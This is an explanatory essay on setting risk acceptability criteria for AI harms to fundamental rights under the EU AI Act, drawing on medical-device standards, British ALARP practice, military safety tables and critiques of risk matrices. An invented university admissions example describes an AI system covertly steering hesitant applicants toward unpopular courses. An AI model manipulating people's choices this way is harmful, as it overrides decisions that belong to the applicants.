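# Setting risk acceptability criteria for AI harms to rights, equality and autonomy

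## What does it mean to call a risk acceptable?

Risk management means finding out how a product could hurt someone, making that harm less likely or less serious, and deciding whether the remaining danger is low enough for the product to go on sale. Makers of machinery and medical devices have long done this, using a vocabulary maintained by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require developers of some AI systems to do the same for harm to people's fundamental rights.

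### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, the live wiring inside an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, is a hazard whenever the pump has power, but it hurts nobody while the casing is intact. If the casing cracks and a nurse touches it, the nurse is exposed to the hazard, which engineers call a hazardous situation. The harm is the burn or cardiac arrest that follows.

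Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, and probability is how likely it is to occur. According to ISO/IEC, probability depends on how often people are near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the pump, these are how often staff touch the casing, how often casings crack, and whether a person can pull away in time.

Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition gives no formula for combining the two, so it doesn't determine whether a minor burn once in a thousand uses is a greater risk than a death once in a million. The AI Act uses almost the same wording, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act's terms "probability", "severity" and "combination" are all open to interpretation.

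Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has taken steps to reduce it. Among these steps, design changes come first, such as lowering the voltage inside a pump. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings come last because users do not always read them.

### Estimating, evaluating and accepting

People often use "assessing" a risk to cover several different judgements. Estimating a risk means putting values on its probability and severity, using evidence such as test results or records of past accidents. Evaluating it means comparing that estimate with a rule about which risks are permitted. Accepting it means going ahead while knowing what risk remains.

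Suppose the pump's manufacturer has a rule that its pumps may cause no more than one serious burn per million hours of use. Such a rule is a risk acceptability criterion. The engineers estimate three burns per million hours, so the pump fails. They fit a thicker casing, the estimate drops to one burn in two million hours, and the pump passes. The company decides to sell it. Nobody had to ask during the evaluation whether the pump's benefits justify a burn every two million hours, because whoever chose the limit had already decided how much risk was acceptable.

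The distinction matters when people disagree. Better data can correct a wrong estimate. But a nurses' union that thinks one burn per million hours is too many may agree with all of the engineers' figures, and another year of testing won't change its mind.

Acceptance, too, can involve more than one party. *Medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) makes the manufacturer responsible for judging whether the residual risks are acceptable and the device is fit for the market. Whether to use the device on a particular patient is a separate decision that the standard does not cover, and a device that meets every criterion can still be wrong for that patient. The decision requires weighing the residual risks against the expected benefits of the procedure, which sometimes cannot be done without a doctor who knows the patient's health, or without the patient's own opinion.

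### A value judgement, fixed in advance

The number in the rule depends partly on society's values. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk, which they treat as the same thing as acceptable risk, as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The other considerations they list are the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands the product has to meet, its suitability for its purpose, and cost-effectiveness. An engineer can inform judgements about all of these, but none of them can be measured on the pump with an instrument.

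ISO requires manufacturers of medical devices to establish "objective criteria" for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable levels. "Objective" is best understood here to mean that two competent people who apply a criterion to the same risk estimate should reach the same verdict. It cannot mean that there is a correct threshold to discover, since ISO also recognises that each stakeholder may value a risk differently. People's views vary with their culture, education and state of health, and with the character of the risk, including whether exposure seems involuntary, whether the cause is poorly understood, and whether the danger falls on a vulnerable group.

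The manufacturer has to set the criterion before the assessment because a company that has paid for a design and seen the test results has a strong motive to decide that those results are good enough. ISO therefore requires manufacturers to set out, in the risk management plan, both the method for judging the overall residual risk and the criteria for accepting it. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for a similar temptation under the AI Act, where developers who choose how to measure risk can pick a method that puts their own system in a lower category, with lighter duties. ISO/IEC still want the tolerable level reviewed after it is set, especially when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

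No product that people use can meet a criterion of zero risk, because all products contain hazards and so carry some residual risk. The pump's manufacturer could eliminate the risk from its pumps by not making any, but patients would then have to do without them. Members of the public often take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. The guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody mistakes the name for a guarantee. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so calling a product "safe" also involves a value judgement.

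### Fundamental rights

A fundamental right is a right that a constitution or charter protects. The main text in EU law is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which includes rights to human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, education and an effective remedy before a court. These rights primarily bind public authorities. Some also bind private companies, either through legislation such as data protection law or through court rulings.

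CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a risk management standard to support the AI Act. Their May 2026 draft, prEN 18228 (available as iTeh's *AI Risk Management*), includes a short legal glossary that distinguishes absolute rights from qualified ones. Nobody may limit an absolute right under any circumstances, even in a declared state of emergency. Freedom from torture is the usual example. Police who torture a suspect to find a bomb have violated that right, whatever they learn. The law allows others to limit a qualified right, such as privacy, under certain conditions. A judge can therefore authorise the search of a house.

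An interference with a right is an act that limits someone's enjoyment of it, whether or not the act is justified. A violation is an interference that can't be justified. Every interference with an absolute right is therefore a violation. When the right is qualified, a court applies the proportionality test to decide whether the interference is justified. It asks whether the interference has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a milder measure would have been enough, and whether it strikes a fair balance.

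*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems intended for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The lawmakers concede that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that the interference is justified because it protects the rights of others, has a basis in law, leaves the essence of both freedoms intact and is narrow enough to be proportionate. The ban does not cover cartoonish images, for example, or images that the person has agreed to. If the lawmakers are right, the ban interferes with the rights of a developer who has to withdraw a "nudification" app, but does not violate them.

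In the draft on iTeh, the committee has added interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm, alongside injury to health. It also specifies that an interference need not leave anyone worse off. Looking at someone's private data without consent interferes with their privacy even if it has no further consequences, and covert surveillance can do so even if the target never finds out.

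A developer using this definition has to ask whether an interference with a right is justified at all, as well as how much interference to tolerate. The question of justification doesn't arise for a burn, which is always bad, but an interference may be lawful, and occasionally the law requires it. Engineering criteria were designed only to decide how much harm to tolerate.

### The problem, and an invented university

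Article 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an explainer from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the new European standard as an extension of the medical-device approach, under which developers must set criteria for when a risk of discrimination or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. The draft standard does not specify acceptable levels. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on the discussion forum of the EU-funded standardisation project StandICT, Prinzie wrote that many methods exist for defining acceptable residual risks to health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are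 lacking, and asked readers to suggest some. The only reply recommended transparency, the involvement of affected people and work across disciplines, but included no method that a developer could use. Developers have more time than before, but it is still limited, since the rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

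Prinzie gives the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects from an education programme. A fuller version of that case makes the difficulty easier to examine, though the university, the company and all the figures are invented.

A company sells an admissions system to a large university. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the university is the deployer, which uses it. Each year 20,000 people apply for 5,000 places. Group A has 16,000 applicants and group B has 4,000, and the groups differ in a characteristic on which EU law forbids discrimination, such as ethnic origin. The system ranks applicants using their transcripts, test scores and personal statements, and the university admits the top 5,000. The system also recommends courses to people as they fill in the online application form. The European Commission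 lists automated admissions systems among the high-risk uses of AI, and says a badly designed system may violate rights including the right to education and the right not to suffer discrimination.

One applicant in four gets a place. If both groups succeeded at that rate, the university would admit 4,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. It turns down 15,000 people whether or not the groups' rates are equal. Since no ranking can reduce that number, rejection alone cannot be the harm that the provider has to drive towards zero. Any harm must lie in how the system treats people during the selection process.

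If the system learned from past decisions that undervalued applicants from group B, it may rank them below equally qualified applicants from group A. Every hundred places that move from B to A for this reason cut group B's success rate by 2.5 percentage points but raise group A's by only about 0.6, because group A is larger. Unlike the nurse with the burned hand, who knows what happened, a rejected applicant from group B cannot tell whether the system was biased or whether a fair ranking would also have led to rejection.

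The course recommendations can go wrong even if nobody loses a place because of them. Suppose the system adapts to the university's aim of filling its less popular courses, and starts presenting these as the best match to applicants who seem hesitant. Someone who had meant to study medicine applies for food science, gets in and never learns why the website suggested it. The system has steered a choice that was the applicant's to make, even though the applicant may be content with the result.

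Or the ranking may be fair and the advice honest, but nobody can contest a decision. When a rejected applicant asks for reasons, the admissions office has only a score, the company treats the model as a trade secret, and no member of staff has the authority to change the outcome. A patient can refuse the pump, but an applicant who wants to study at this university has to go through the system. This last failure also looks odd as a risk because it is certain to affect all 15,000 rejected applicants every year, including those whom any fair procedure would have turned down.

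## How do safety engineers decide that a risk is acceptable?

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard whose approach Europe's AI standard extends, lays out a procedure that manufacturers follow from the first design until the last device goes out of use. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to choose one and then show that the finished device meets it.

### The policy and the plan

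According to ISO/TR 24971, the guidance on applying ISO 14971, only a company's top management can assign responsibilities, set priorities and provide resources, so top management writes the policy on how the company will set its criteria (ISO, 2020). The policy has to take account of the law wherever the company means to sell the device, international standards, the known concerns of patients, doctors and others, and the "state of the art", which here means the technology and practice generally accepted as good in the field rather than the most advanced. Engineers use the policy to derive criteria for a particular device, or for a family of similar ones, and put them in the risk management plan.

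Van Vroonhoven, convener of the group responsible for ISO 14971, writes in the white paper *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that "a risk chart by itself is not the criteria". People often picture the criteria as such a chart, the risk matrix, which is a coloured grid of severity against probability. For familiar hazards, many of the criteria come from technical standards. If a standard limits the electric current that may leak through a pump's casing, a pump that stays under the limit can be accepted without a matrix. Van Vroonhoven finds the matrix most useful for risks that no standard or regulation covers.

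### A mistyped dose

Suppose a company is designing an infusion pump that gives morphine to patients after surgery. (The company and its figures are invented.) The engineers first write down what the pump is for, who will use it and where. Then they list its hazards and work out how people could be exposed to each one.

One hazard is the morphine. A nurse who means to enter a rate of 2.0 types 20 and starts the pump without noticing, so the patient receives ten times the intended dose. The pump hasn't malfunctioned, but the engineers must still count this as a risk of the pump, because ISO requires manufacturers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and people predictably mistype numbers. A device can also be hazardous when used correctly. ISO's example is the defibrillator, which shocks patients as part of its normal operation.

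To estimate the risk, the engineers can split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

P = P1 × P2

From tests with nurses and records from older pumps, the engineers estimate that a tenfold overdose will reach a patient in 1 infusion out of 2,000. Doctors advise that 1 in 40 of these patients would die, so the probability of death is 1 in 80,000 infusions. Another 1 in 4 would need emergency treatment and recover, a probability of 1 in 8,000 infusions. The engineers keep both figures. Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst outcome, since a milder harm that happens more often can be the greater risk.

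Other risks are harder to quantify. A worn part fails at random, and engineers can often estimate how often. A software mistake is what ISO calls a systematic fault. It causes a failure every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, and stays hidden until then. ISO says there is no consensus on how to quantify the probability of such faults, and advises manufacturers to focus on preventing them. When nobody can estimate the probability, the company may base its criterion on severity alone. For instance, it might require that no single software error can cause a fatal dose, however unlikely the error seems.

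ISO's definition of harm for medical devices does not mention rights. Suppose a hacker breaks into the pump and publishes the names of patients and the drugs they receive. In its guidance, ISO treats a loss of confidentiality as an event that can lead to harm, meaning injury to a patient or damage to property. Van Vroonhoven lists unauthorised access to data among the levels of damage to property or the environment, next to repairable damage to the device. The engineers can therefore record the leak as a step towards an injury or as damage to property, but they have nowhere to record that it interfered with the patients' privacy.

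### The matrix

The company takes its severity levels from *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (Elahi, 2022), a textbook by a contributor to the ISO standard. A negligible harm is at most an inconvenience or temporary discomfort. A minor harm is a temporary injury that needs no medical treatment, and a major harm needs medical or surgical treatment. A critical harm is permanent, and the fifth level is death. Elahi also uses five probability bands to rate how often a part fails. The company applies these bands to the probability of harm per infusion and decides for itself what goes in each cell.

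| Probability per infusion | Negligible | Minor | Major | Critical | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 1,000 or more) | Reduce | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Probable (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Accept | Reduce | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Occasional (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Accept | Reduce | Reduce | Reject | Reject |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) | Accept | Accept | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce |
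| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

Under the company's plan, a risk in an "accept" cell passes. If a risk is in a "reduce" cell, the engineers must look for practicable ways to lower it further, and if they find none, they must show that the pump's benefits outweigh it. If a risk is in a "reject" cell, the company will not sell the pump.

Death from a mistyped rate, at 1 in 80,000, falls in the "occasional" row and the "fatal" column. Emergency treatment, at 1 in 8,000, is "probable" and "major". Both cells are marked "reject". Grids like this are seriously flawed as measures of risk, but the procedure is easy to follow, and anyone with the estimates can check the result.

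### Adding an alarm

ISO prefers safe design to protective measures, and protective measures to information, so the company considers design first. The safest design would be a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose. But a fixed upper limit on the rate would exclude some cancer patients, who have taken opioids for months and need doses that would kill someone else. The engineers therefore turn to protective measures. They program the pump to sound an alarm whenever the rate exceeds the usual maximum for the drug, and to wait until the nurse confirms or corrects the rate.

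Printing a warning in the manual instead might have achieved little. ISO describes a case in which a manufacturer warned users not to reuse a single-use device. Tests showed that users would understand both the instruction and the danger, but that some were likely to reuse the device anyway.

The company has to verify that the alarm is in the product and works. In trials, the alarm leads nurses to correct 9 out of 10 errors.

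| Harm from the overdose | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency treatment | 1 in 8,000 (probable): reject | 1 in 80,000 (occasional): reduce |
| Death | 1 in 80,000 (occasional): reject | 1 in 800,000 (remote): reduce |

The alarm makes overdoses less likely but not less severe, so each risk moves down within its column. If the pumps had always had the alarm, the manufacturer would fill in only the "after" figures, because van Vroonhoven discourages estimating what a device's risk would be without a control that is part of its design.

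The engineers must also check whether the alarm creates new risks. It will sound for every cancer patient who properly receives a high dose, and nurses who hear it ten times a day may learn to confirm the dose without checking it.

### Weighing the benefits

If the engineers find no other practicable way to reduce the risk, ISO allows the company to ask whether the pump's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The draft ISO guidance, as quoted in Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, called for objective evidence in this analysis, not purely theoretical risks and benefits.

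The company compares the pump with the usual alternative, having nurses inject morphine by hand every few hours. Among 800,000 patients on the pump, the company expects mistyped rates to cause 1 death and 10 emergencies. Judging by hospital records, dosing errors with injections would cause 4 deaths and 30 emergencies among the same number of patients. The pump also relieves pain more steadily. The company concludes that the benefits outweigh the risk.

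The comparison is easy because the pump does better on every count. If injections caused no deaths but left patients in pain for several hours a day, the company would have to decide whether better pain relief for 800,000 people is worth one death.

Two features of the medical case make it easier to defend weighing benefits against risks. First, ISO's definition of benefit covers positive effects on an individual's health, on the management of patients and on public health, so the company cannot count its profits as a benefit. Second, the patient who bears the risk is usually the one whose pain the pump relieves, so the company usually avoids the harder question of whether one person's benefit can justify a risk to someone else.

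If the benefits had not outweighed the risk, the company could have changed the pump or narrowed its intended use, for example by excluding patients with weak breathing. Otherwise, it would have had to abandon the project. The company's plan is stricter than ISO requires, because ISO would let it try to weigh benefits against a risk even in a "reject" cell. A manufacturer of artificial hearts might need that option, since a device that kills many of its users could still be the best hope for people who would otherwise die within weeks.

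### Adding up the risks, and watching them

A device can be too risky overall even if each of its risks is acceptable. Suppose the pump could kill a patient in 12 unrelated ways, each with a probability of 1 in 800,000. Each risk falls in a "reduce" cell and passes its own benefit-risk analysis. Together they would kill about 1 patient in 67,000, a probability the company would have rejected for a single risk. ISO therefore requires manufacturers to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of the device. According to van Vroonhoven, they may compare the device with similar ones on the market and consult a team of experts who know how people use it. The criteria for the overall risk may differ from those for individual risks.

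The company then tells users about the significant risks that remain. This disclosure lets a doctor decide whether to use this pump on this patient, whereas a warning instructs the nurse to do something, such as check the rate. Before the first sale, the company also reviews whether it has carried out its plan, and an authorized person signs the report.

ISO expects manufacturers to actively collect information after the sale, not just wait for complaints. Limited monitoring may be enough for a device with a long history, while a novel treatment may need follow-up studies of patients. Suppose reports from busy wards show that nurses have become so used to the alarm that it now stops only 1 error in 10. The probability of death rises to about 1 in 89,000, which is back in a "reject" cell, and the company has to act on pumps that hospitals already own. The company would also have to reassess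 the risk if a safer technology appeared, even if nothing had gone wrong, because the state of the art would have changed.

### When to stop: the British rule

The company stopped reducing the risk when it found nothing further that was "practicable". British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Court of Appeal interpreted the phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, reproduces the passage in which the court describes an owner weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs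 its benefit.

In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. Its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb as a starting point. For risks to workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the multiple is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

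These factors can decide a case. Suppose a supplier offers the pump company a barcode scanner that reads the prescription and sets the rate, which would halve the remaining risk of death. A thousand pumps will deliver 800,000 infusions over their working lives, so scanners on all of them would prevent half a death on average. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the benefit £500,000, leaving the non-fatal overdoses aside. If each scanner costs £2,000, the bill is £2 million, four times the benefit. With a factor of 2 the company may refuse the scanners, and with a factor of 10 it must buy them. (HSE's rules are for employers, not for the design of medical devices, but the reasoning carries over.)

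HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving a risk as it is, and employers can't use one to justify doing less than established good practice requires. The rule's legal basis has also drawn criticism. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and is older than the 1974 Act under which HSE now works.

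### Yearly limits on the risk of death

ALARP on its own sets no ceiling, because a sufficiently valuable activity could justify any risk that was expensive to reduce. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, the regulator therefore placed the rule inside a wider framework. Risks in an upper region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances. Risks in a lower region are "broadly acceptable", meaning small enough that people treat similar ones as trivial in daily life. In between are risks that people tolerate for the sake of some benefit, on condition that someone keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. (HSE thus distinguishes tolerable from acceptable, where ISO and IEC treat the two as the same.)

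For the risk of death, HSE gives figures for the boundaries:

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to an individual |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million |

The upper limits reflect what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below those limits, decisions depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits. HSE combined the two approaches because it saw faults in each. Weighing costs and benefits alone sets no maximum on the risk to one person, and applying limits alone can lead to planning for unrealistic worst cases at enormous expense.

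HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). Both rates are far below the limit. HSE also calls the limits guidelines that people should interpret with common sense.

Public concern often matters more than the size of the risk. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they were endangering tenants, many of them young, to save a little money. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though such deaths had been rare. Both cases concern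 physical harm, and the public objected to how people had treated those in their care as well as to the number of deaths.

HSE regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE traces this limit to a political decision about a single cluster of industrial plants, at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE's advisers later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

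### When to stop: the European rule for devices

EU law on medical devices replaces "reasonably practicable" with "as far as possible", or AFAP. Read literally, this would be impossible to satisfy, because a manufacturer can always add another safeguard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines the phrase as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The fixed limit on the pump's rate illustrates this condition, because it would have prevented more overdoses, but only by denying some cancer patients the relief they needed.

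This definition does not mention cost. The barcode scanner reduces the risk without reducing the treatment's benefit, so under the European rule the company should fit it even if it costs ten times what the benefit is worth. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a set of questions and answers from the British standards body BSI, describes the method as adding controls one after another until they no longer reduce the risk or begin to worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

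If manufacturers must reduce every risk as far as possible, that includes risks in the matrix's "accept" cells, so the matrix cannot show when to stop. Van Vroonhoven is more accommodating than BSI. Where no standard or regulation supplies an end point, the white paper says a company can use a risk chart to decide when it has reduced a risk "as far as possible". That is workable, but the manufacturer's own choice of cells then helps determine how much risk reduction the law requires.

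The state of the art provides some outside check. A recital to the EU's sister regulation on diagnostic tests (EUR-Lex) says that manufacturers should fulfil the duty in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art in medicine. If most rival pumps have scanners, a company whose pump lacks one will struggle to argue that it has done everything possible.

Cost is still part of the political debate over the device rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify those rules. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission argues that several requirements are out of proportion to the actual risks, and that expensive rules can also hurt patients if small manufacturers respond by withdrawing their products.

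The device regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, which have no health benefit to weigh against a risk. For these products, the lawmakers require either no risk at all or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection, but they do not say what that maximum is.

### Deaths, pollution and money on one scale

Safety engineers already rate very different losses on one scale. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks harm to people, damage to the environment and financial loss in a single table. This precedent weakens the objection that harms to rights differ too much in kind from one another, and from injuries, to share a scale.

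| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more working days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
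| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Less than $100,000 |

An accident falls into a category if it causes any one of the outcomes in that row. The table sorts hazards by how much attention they need and by who may accept them. It does not set the value of a life at $10 million, since one death and fifty deaths both count as catastrophic. The department defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so a risk becomes acceptable when the right official signs off on it. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still uses the standard, matching the "high" risks in one unit's matrix to it. The standard now covers hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on US defence procurement.

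The dollar amounts that the table equates with harm to people are conventions. The Naval Safety Command uses a similar scale to classify actual accidents, and it puts a death in the same top class as damage of only $2.5 million. The Department of Defense raised the dollar values when it revised its standard in 2012, although there was no new evidence about the worth of a life.

Such a scale still works, partly because people agree on what has happened. A doctor can certify a death, an employer can count lost working days and an accountant can add up the repair bill. Two investigators with opposite views on military spending will put the same crash in the same class.

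Because engineers agree on the classes, they can also count the accidents in each one. Each accident that the Navy classifies adds to a record that engineers can use to check their estimates for the next aircraft. The pump company used data from older pumps in the same way.

The values come from settled practice. HSE took its £1 million from the figure the transport department used to appraise new roads, and it often values a major injury by how society rates it against the risk of death. It uses higher figures for risks that the public particularly dreads. People can dispute all these figures, but a regulator that borrows one others have used publicly for years has less to defend than a company that makes one up for its own product.

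People do not fully agree on how to weigh even physical harms. HSE says there are no generally accepted weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, for a death from a dreaded disease such as cancer, or for irreversible effects on future generations. Better records would not settle how much weight to give a child's death, because the facts of such a death are as clear as those of any other.

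Suppose the company behind the university's admissions system wanted to add a column for discrimination to the military table. It would have no agreed way to decide whether rejecting a qualified applicant because of past bias against group B belongs in the same row as a lost working day or a permanent disability. It would also start with few recorded incidents, because rejected applicants cannot tell whether bias was the cause.

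## How reliable is the severity-probability matrix?

A matrix like the pump company's is quick to use, but it can give the smaller of two risks the worse rating, even when the harm is physical and the estimates are perfect. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows when this happens, and critics of the matrix have built on the article ever since.

### A smaller risk with a higher rating

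Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each scale into five equal bins, numbered 1 to 5. Multiplying the two bin numbers gives the rating. The risk's actual size is its expected loss, which is probability times severity.

| | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.41 (bin 3) | 0.41 (bin 3) | 9 | 0.168 |
| Risk B | 0.39 (bin 2) | 0.59 (bin 3) | 6 | 0.230 |

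Risk B is more than a third larger than risk A, but a company that worked down the list of ratings would deal with A first. A's probability is just inside bin 3 and B's is just below it, so a difference of 0.02 puts B a whole level lower. The much larger difference in severity doesn't affect the ratings, because 0.41 and 0.59 fall in the same bin.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example using MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class. But an ounce is negligible damage and ten pounds is at least marginal, so the first leak rates "medium" and the second "high", even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An engineer could avoid this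 mistake by treating a week of small spills as one event, but then the rating depends on how the engineer describes the leak.

### Cox's conditions

Cox asked what a matrix would need to avoid the worst of these mistakes. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, sets out three conditions and goes through most of the proofs. Here, red cells are those with the highest rating and green cells are those with the lowest.

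Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness means that a small rise in both probability and severity can never take a risk straight from green to red, because a cell of another colour always lies between them. Consistent colouring means that risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, because cell edges are horizontal and vertical, while risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, where a rise in severity offsets a fall in probability. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the reverse, and all other cells get an intermediate colour.

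Under weak consistency alone, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Risks A and B are in neighbouring cells, and if A's cell were red and B's green, a green risk would be larger than a red one. Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the leftmost column, where probability or severity may be close to zero. A harm with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.009, smaller than many risks in the green bottom-left corner. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because if it had only red and green, the two would touch somewhere.

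To meet all three conditions, a matrix must be green throughout the leftmost column and bottom row, with no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one possible pattern, with red in the top-right cell, green along the left and bottom, and yellow elsewhere. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with a block of four red cells in the top-right corner. Krisper notes that a five-by-five matrix has two possible patterns.

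The pump company's matrix breaks these rules. It accepts a negligible harm that occurs slightly less than once in 1,000 infusions, but rejects a minor harm that occurs slightly more often than that. A slight increase in discomfort and frequency can therefore move a risk from "accept" to "reject", which betweenness forbids. The company could fix this by changing one cell to "reduce".

The company might, however, defend another departure from Cox's rules, which would put every improbable death in an "accept" cell because a probability near zero makes the expected loss near zero too. The company marked that cell "reduce" because it wants its engineers to examine every way the pump could kill someone. ISO's definition of risk allows this, since it does not equate risk with probability times severity. Cox's theorem applies to matrices meant to track that product.

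JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a review by the petroleum researchers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers that promoted the risk matrix as good practice. Most of the papers coloured the cells of their matrices inconsistently.

### Worse than tossing a coin

Even a well-coloured matrix distinguishes between few risks. According to Cox, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even though they differ enormously. In an example in JPT, the top class of financial loss starts at $20 million, so it would also include a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil-well blowout.

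A risk matrix can rank risks worse than random when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix for risks whose frequency and severity always add up to the same total. If the total is 0.75 and "high" begins at 0.5 on both scales, a risk with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. It is high on one scale and low on the other, so it rates "medium", with an expected loss of 0.09. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it rates "low", although its expected loss is higher, at 0.14.

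In this example, the matrix ranks every pair of a "medium" and a "low" risk in the wrong order, because all the "medium" risks have expected losses below 0.125 and none of the "low" risks do.

 Whenever this matrix ranks one risk above another, it gets the order wrong, whereas someone tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency to fall as severity rises wherever managers have already made the worst accidents rare. The pump fits this pattern, since mistyped doses cause fewer deaths than emergencies. To see how much this matters in practice, they rated 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1. Risks rated "low" differed by up to a thousandfold, but none was larger than a risk rated "medium". A reversal appeared only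 when they added invented risks, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Cox's worst case is therefore possible with realistic figures, but it did not occur among the actual infections. Even this result depends on the severity numbers they chose, which ran from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV.

### Numbers without a unit

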